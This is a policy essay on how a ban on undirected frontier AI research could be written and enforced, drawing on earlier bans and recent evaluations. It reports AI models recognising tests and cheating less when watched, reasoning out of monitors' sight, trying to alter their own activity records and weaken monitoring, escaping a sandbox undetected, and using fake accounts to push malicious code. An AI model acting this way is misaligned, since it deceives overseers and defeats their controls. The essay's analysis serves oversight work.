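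Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used the weeks for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a normal break.

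The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, which projects when AI will reach certain milestones with and without a given delay. Lifland (2026) reports the figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and says it is probably slightly too low.

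The model is based on "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which speeds up research and so leads to better algorithms. To judge how close this process is to taking off, the forecasters estimate how much AI currently speeds up programmers, which they call uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles and project that trend forward. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, three doublings would take them to 2, 3 and then 5 times. The projection continues until a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

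A six-week delay has little effect in this model because Anthropic can keep looking for better algorithms with the models it has, then use what it finds when pretraining starts in January. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period would apply to each new model, so its effects would add up. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

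All these estimates are very uncertain, and they share the same assumptions about how strongly AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer pause, so it has some interest in showing that a short delay achieves little. But its main point, that a company still makes progress if it postpones one training run and carries on with its research, doesn't depend on exact figures. The delay may still have been worthwhile, since Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, and the estimates don't measure either.

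### Would a ban make people safer?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), that critics of the industry rely too heavily on slowing AI down. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will adapt slowly, which will limit how fast AI changes society. For instance, drugs discovered faster would still need years of clinical trials. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they would put more effort into resilience, meaning preparing society to withstand harm from AI. They concede that slowing AI down can provide valuable time.

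The argument about slow organisations is more convincing for AI's benefits than for its dangers. A hospital needs approval and trained staff before it can use a new treatment, but a criminal with a new way to break into computers needs neither. The case for resilience is stronger, because a ban on future models would do nothing about those that people have already downloaded, and governments could strengthen their defences whether or not they adopted a ban.

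Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to automating research. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Both findings could be right, since AI can speed up researchers a great deal before it can write a good paper alone.

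Some opponents fear that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, that a pause would probably destroy that enthusiasm, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, thinks a permanent pause is unlikely because people won't forget about the technology if it is so valuable (*Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace, 2026). Research on recombinant DNA resumed within months of the 1974 pause, and federal money for the two paused flu projects returned after more than four years. Neither depended on private investment on the scale that AI does, but an industry can still recover even if it has to wait for investors to return.

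The most common objection is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

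Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and may steal the models. Slowing American companies helps only while China is behind and depends on American work. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

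The objection is stronger for longer pauses. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A waiting period that delayed American companies by two to five months could fit within that lead, even if it did not slow China. Lifland thinks developers need many years to make superintelligence safe, and a ban that long would need China's agreement because it would outlast the American lead.

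## Which lessons carry over to bans on frontier AI capabilities?

The most important lesson is that bans held best when they forbade things few people badly wanted. This is discouraging for AI, because a system that could do AI research by itself would be worth a great deal to the companies closest to building one. In other respects, AI is easier to restrict. Few companies can train frontier models, they all need scarce chips, and their computers keep detailed records, so a government could require them to get approval before certain work begins. But it could not safely rely on test scores to decide who had broken the rule, because the newest models often recognise when they are being tested.

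### What companies would give up

Good substitutes did more than any other feature to keep the earlier bans in place. If a law stopped companies from letting models do research unsupervised, the substitute would be research that people direct and AI carries out. This substitute works well as long as the people contribute something the model can't.

AI companies still seem to need people to do AI research. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and, though uncertain, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate this research. A company that kept people in charge would therefore lose fairly little today, but it would lose more as models needed less help.

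A ban on all AI help with research would already slow AI companies considerably. If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, the company without AI would work at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice, a cut of 40 percent. These figures are rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Even so, the ban would be what Downs and colleagues call a deep agreement, which needs strong enforcement because a company that broke it could pull ahead of those that didn't.

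Undirected research is therefore easiest to forbid before it works well. But the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons was also adopted early and still failed, so an early AI ban would need working enforcement before anyone was tempted to break it.

### Capabilities that nobody ordered

Governments could restrict blinding lasers early because engineers had to build them deliberately. AI developers usually train a general model and then test it to find out what it can do. To comply with a rule against building a model with a particular skill, they would have to predict the result of training, and officials overseeing pathogen research never agreed on how to make that kind of prediction. A model's abilities can also grow after training, when people give it better tools or more computing time per task.

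A trained model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and a copy appeared on a public message board about a week later. San Francisco's police could end their own face searches by shutting down one system, but deleting a model from a company's servers doesn't remove copies elsewhere. A capability ban therefore has to apply during training, with pauses to test the unfinished model, and require strong security for the weights until the tests are over.

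A rule that applies only when a company sells a product would also miss the most important use of AI models, which is in the company's own research. Companies sometimes use models this way before releasing them, and customers and journalists see little of this work.

### Few developers and long records

A ban on undirected frontier research would bind perhaps one or two dozen companies worldwide, far fewer than the number of police officers or fertility clinics that the earlier bans cover. These companies depend on advanced chips that very few manufacturers can produce, and on data centres too large to hide easily. Austin's detectives could ask one helpful colleague to run a search for them, but a company that wanted someone else to run a large AI experiment would need a supplier with thousands of chips, and a government could license those suppliers.

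Some AI companies have already accepted outside inspection voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

The records can be detailed, and a developer can search them more thoroughly than any police department could search its officers' conversations. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, they found some that the search had missed, including those of a fourth incident from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs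 of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The fourth incident became known because an outsider asked for the files, which suggests that inspectors need a legal right to see them. At present, companies decide what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Keeping the evidence from competitors is fair, but that would be a poor reason to withhold it from a regulator.

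The records are also becoming less revealing. Inspectors can read a model's actions and the reasoning it writes while working, but models can now do more without writing anything down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out its working in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

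*Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems in exchange for more capability. A ban that relied on records would need a rule like this, because otherwise companies could comply with the ban while the records became useless.

### Tests that models recognise

A ban on a capability requires testing whether models have it, and a test is informative only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt that models do. In 96 percent of cases in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated.

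This matters because the evidence so far suggests that the model sometimes behaves differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the auditors found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a concrete choice it made. Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

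A small experiment with a sister model suggests how large this effect could be. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When one added line in the instructions said the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 percent to 53. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a law allowed only models that cheat in fewer than 10 percent of runs, Fable 5.2 would have passed this test only when told it was part of a benchmark.

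Experts can disagree about what a good test result means even when they have studied the same models. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because they were better trained or because they recognized the test. A regulator would have to settle that disagreement before deciding whether a model had passed.

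These findings concern how models behave, and there is less evidence that models hide what they can do. But a developer facing a ban would have a reason to train a model to do badly on the official test or refuse to take it. Refusals already complicate research. Two of Anthropic's models refused one of the eight tasks in a recent benchmark, and the researchers reasonably recorded no result for them on that task. If a regulator did the same, a developer could avoid the hardest part of the official test by training its model to refuse it.

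Testing a model against a threshold is therefore much better at showing that it has a forbidden ability than that it lacks one. A model that designs excellent experiments in a test clearly has the ability, but one that does poorly may lack the ability, the willingness or the right tools. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach to misconduct, in which evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the people it targets as simulated.

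Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when they found that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. European regulators added tests on the road. The equivalent for AI is to measure how much a company's models speed up its real work, as METR did over 11 weeks at Anthropic.

Those measurements are hard to game but imprecise, which matters most when a company is close to the limit. In August 2026 Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version said the company had plausibly passed that figure, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but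 said the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If the threshold had been law, a lot of money would have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2. Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*) expects companies to change or find a way to ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The remedy is to let someone other than the company set the threshold and judge the result. METR does not do that now. When it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026).

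### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results, which is close to what a ban on automated research would have to measure. The model plans the experiments, and an AI coding agent, the same one for every contestant, carries them out. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each of eight tasks as the standard. If a model needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20, its compute multiplier is 2.

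Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would grow about 16-fold in a year. If lawmakers set a limit at half the experts' efficiency when the leading models had just reached that level, and reviewed it a year later, the leading models would by then be about eight times as efficient as the experts.

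The doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to five months, so a year could bring a fivefold change or a more than hundredfold one. Officials are also often late. The White House finished its pathogen policy more than ten months after the deadline, and at the TasteVal rate, that delay alone would allow a tenfold change.

Jaffe and Sherburn found much slower progress when they compared the models' final scores with the experts', ignoring how much computing they used. Those scores doubled only every 14.6 months, so they would less than double between yearly reviews. The two measures probably differ because progress on a task tends to slow towards the end, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's last result much sooner. Efficiency is the better guide to how much research a company can get from its chips, which is what matters for a ban on automated research, but a company negotiating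 the rule would have good reason to propose the final score.

TasteVal is still an easy version of the job, because its tasks have clear scores and need only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could be due to chance. The models also produced no fundamentally new components in the 540 submissions that the researchers classified. This is only limited reassurance, because the human experts produced none either.

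A test also has to specify how much thinking the model may do. In the study, an older model, Opus 5.0, became about 1.4 times as efficient when the researchers made it keep thinking between experiments, though the margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no improvement. A model could pass a test and exceed the limit a month later because its owner paid for more computing.

### A clause against undirected research

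The obvious candidate for an AI ban is research without human direction, which Amodei's proposed speed limit and several other proposals aim at. A workable clause might read:

> A developer may not use an AI system to carry out frontier AI research without human direction, or request or use the results of such research. Frontier AI research means any experiment whose results the developer uses, or intends to use, to make a frontier model more capable. An experiment has human direction if a named employee approved it before it began, can explain its purpose, and was free to refuse it.

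A ban on using a model to improve itself without approval forbids an act, so nobody has to prove what the model can do. The protocol on blinding laser weapons likewise bans using the weapons but not building them. However, a company could still legally own a model capable of improving itself, and a thief could use it without approval. The law would need a separate requirement to secure the model's weights.

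The clause on who is bound should cover every organisation that trains models using more than a set amount of computing. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would do as a start. The clause should also cover these organisations' subsidiaries and contractors, anyone else who holds the weights of such a model, and data centres that rent out large numbers of chips. Government laboratories should be bound too. San Francisco let its sheriff and district attorney exempt themselves, and a defence ministry would want the same exemption.

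Companies run large numbers of small experiments, and requiring approval for each one would be pointless. The clause could let each developer use, say, 10,000 H100-hours a month on unapproved experiments. That is enough for 250 full TasteVal attempts and would cost about $25,000 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn use. Above the allowance, inspectors would match every experiment to an approval and question the employees who gave it.

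Questioning employees matters because approval can become a formality. If agents propose 2,000 experiments a day and 20 people approve them, each person has less than five minutes per experiment in an eight-hour day. Inspectors could pick a few experiments at random and ask the employee who approved each one what it was for. A high score on a capability evaluation would be a reason to inspect more often, but a low score would not exempt anyone from inspection.

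The allowance also has to shrink as models get better at using it. At TasteVal's rate, it should halve each quarter, reaching 625 hours after a year. The regulator could vote for a different figure when new measurements justified it. Without a vote, the halving would continue and the rule would stay roughly as strict as it was at the start.

**Exemptions.** Models could adjust settings within a range that a person had chosen, and could write code that filters data or speeds up calculations, as Amodei also wants to allow. A company could start an urgent security repair without approval, but would have to request approval within 24 hours and discard the results if the regulator refused, much as European police must after an emergency face search. Safety research should not get a blanket exemption, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The regulator could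 instead license particular safety projects and publish how many it had licensed. Pathogen policy exempts most purely computational work, but that exemption would not work for AI because AI research is almost entirely computational.

The clause should have no expiry date, but it should name the body that can recommend ending the ban and the evidence that body needs. For example, outside testers might have to show that they can reliably detect faults an AI system has deliberately hidden in research. The legislature would then vote. The regulator should publish a progress report every six months, because if nobody is responsible for determining whether there is "broad scientific consensus", that condition could keep a ban in place forever or give a government an excuse to drop it.

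### Trying the old ways round it

A company could do what Austin's detectives did and ask someone else to do the banned work. The words "use or request the results" cover this, and a big experiment would leave contracts and payments as evidence. The clause works less well against information that nobody requested. If a foreign laboratory publishes a better training method that its AI found without supervision, American researchers will read it, and no law could sensibly forbid them to. San Francisco permitted unrequested information but made departments log it. Logging might reveal a supplier that provides results suspiciously often, but the recipient would still benefit from them.

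The New Orleans case suggests another danger, a private service that continuously delivers improvements to anyone who subscribes. The clause would bind the service if it trained frontier models, held their weights or rented out enough chips, but a small firm using somebody else's model could escape it. Employees with personal accounts resemble the police officers who took Clearview's free trials. An employee acting alone probably couldn't afford enough computing to matter much, although that will become less true as efficiency improves.

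The clause would not cause the trouble San Francisco had with phones, because it doesn't forbid owning a tool that has a banned feature. It also applies regardless of who pays, so using another budget would not avoid it, though that may have helped Boston University avoid federal review.

Relabelling is a more serious problem. A company could argue that an experiment fell outside the rule because it was product testing or routine tuning, much as EcoHealth Alliance argued that its work on SARS-like viruses fell outside the rule it faced. The definition depends on whether the results make a frontier model more capable, so inspectors could compare the label with what the company later did with the results. The regulator would need its own well-paid technical staff who understood the work, so that it didn't have to rely on the company's assurances as NIH relied on EcoHealth's.

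A company could also forge approvals, as He Jiankui's team did. Employees are the people most likely to notice this, so protecting and rewarding those who report it would help. They would also need an obvious place to report it, which He Jiankui's colleagues lacked.

A banned AI tool may interfere with the evidence, a kind of circumvention that none of the four cases had. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of its internal work. METR found no evidence that they had successfully falsified their reasoning. In a separate AISI test, under the weakest simulated restrictions, Mythos 5.2 escaped a closed computing environment without triggering the monitor in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the figure excludes the many runs in which the model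 refused. Still, approvals and logs under the clause should be stored on systems the research agents can't write to, with a copy held outside the company.

Companies can still avoid a ban by moving abroad, as John Zhang did for his mitochondrial procedure. A national law cannot stop a foreign developer from doing undirected research, but it may be able to restrict that developer's access to chips.

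### Borrowed searches and rented chips

The United States has already faced a version of the Austin problem with its chip controls. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in a third country and use them over the internet. The chips never enter China, just as the Clearview software never entered Austin's police department, but in both cases the user still gets the results.

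According to BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from evading the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule therefore also covers data centres that provide such computing power to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

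The rule covers computing provided "for" such a company as well as "to" it, which should make it harder for the company to rent through a middleman. A second part requires licences for shipping the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It excludes qualifying companies with American headquarters, but the exporter has to report those transactions.

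Austin would have needed roughly this kind of law, requiring Leander to get permission before running a search for anyone in Austin, but it had no authority over Leander. The US government has much more influence over a foreign data centre because the operator wants to keep buying American chips.

Companies could still evade the rule in some of the usual ways. A company could split its work among several data centres so that none provides a "significant" amount, hide who owns it, or use chips made without American technology. The rule was only 16 days old on 5 December, so it is too early to know how many will try.

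It also restricts customers by nationality, whatever they are doing. It covers a Chinese hospital group that needs enough computing, but not an American company running undirected AI research. To support the clause, the licence conditions would have to require large customers to say what they use the chips for, and apply to American companies too.

### Ban the capability, or control the chips?

One view is that governments should control the inputs to AI, such as chips, instead of banning capabilities. Officials can count chips because they are physical objects. Licensing them also stops work before it starts, which is why grant reviews and the FDA's approval process were effective. Capabilities are harder to measure, because a model may detect a test and behave differently. Officials must also judge what the model could do under conditions nobody has tried, and AI companies are best placed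 to dispute that judgement.

Others would rather control how a capability is used than ban it, as Crootof would for autonomous weapons. An AI that finds software flaws is valuable to the people who fix them, and a law against breaking into computers preserves more of that benefit than a ban on the capability. This approach seems right for capabilities that do harm only when somebody misuses them. It is less convincing for automated AI research, where the worry is what a company builds before any customer or victim is involved.

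Supporters of a specific ban can answer that chip controls are too broad, because they also restrict medical research, and too weak, because they become less effective as developers get more out of each chip. A ban on undirected research would also define what companies must not do, so their employees would know what to report. Many of those employees have already asked for a way to slow automated research together, so the norm would start with support inside the profession.

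There is a stronger case for banning companies from conducting undirected research and enforcing the ban through chip licences than for using either measure alone. Inspectors could use the licences to identify sites to check and to deny computing power to any company that refused them entry. The ban would not restrict most other users of the same chips. A law forbidding any model that scored above a certain level on a test would be the weakest choice, because it would depend most on the evaluation.

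The combination would fail if a government valued undirected research more than the agreement, and inspections could at best give other governments some warning. It also would not cover models that people have already downloaded, which would have to be addressed through rules on use and better defences.
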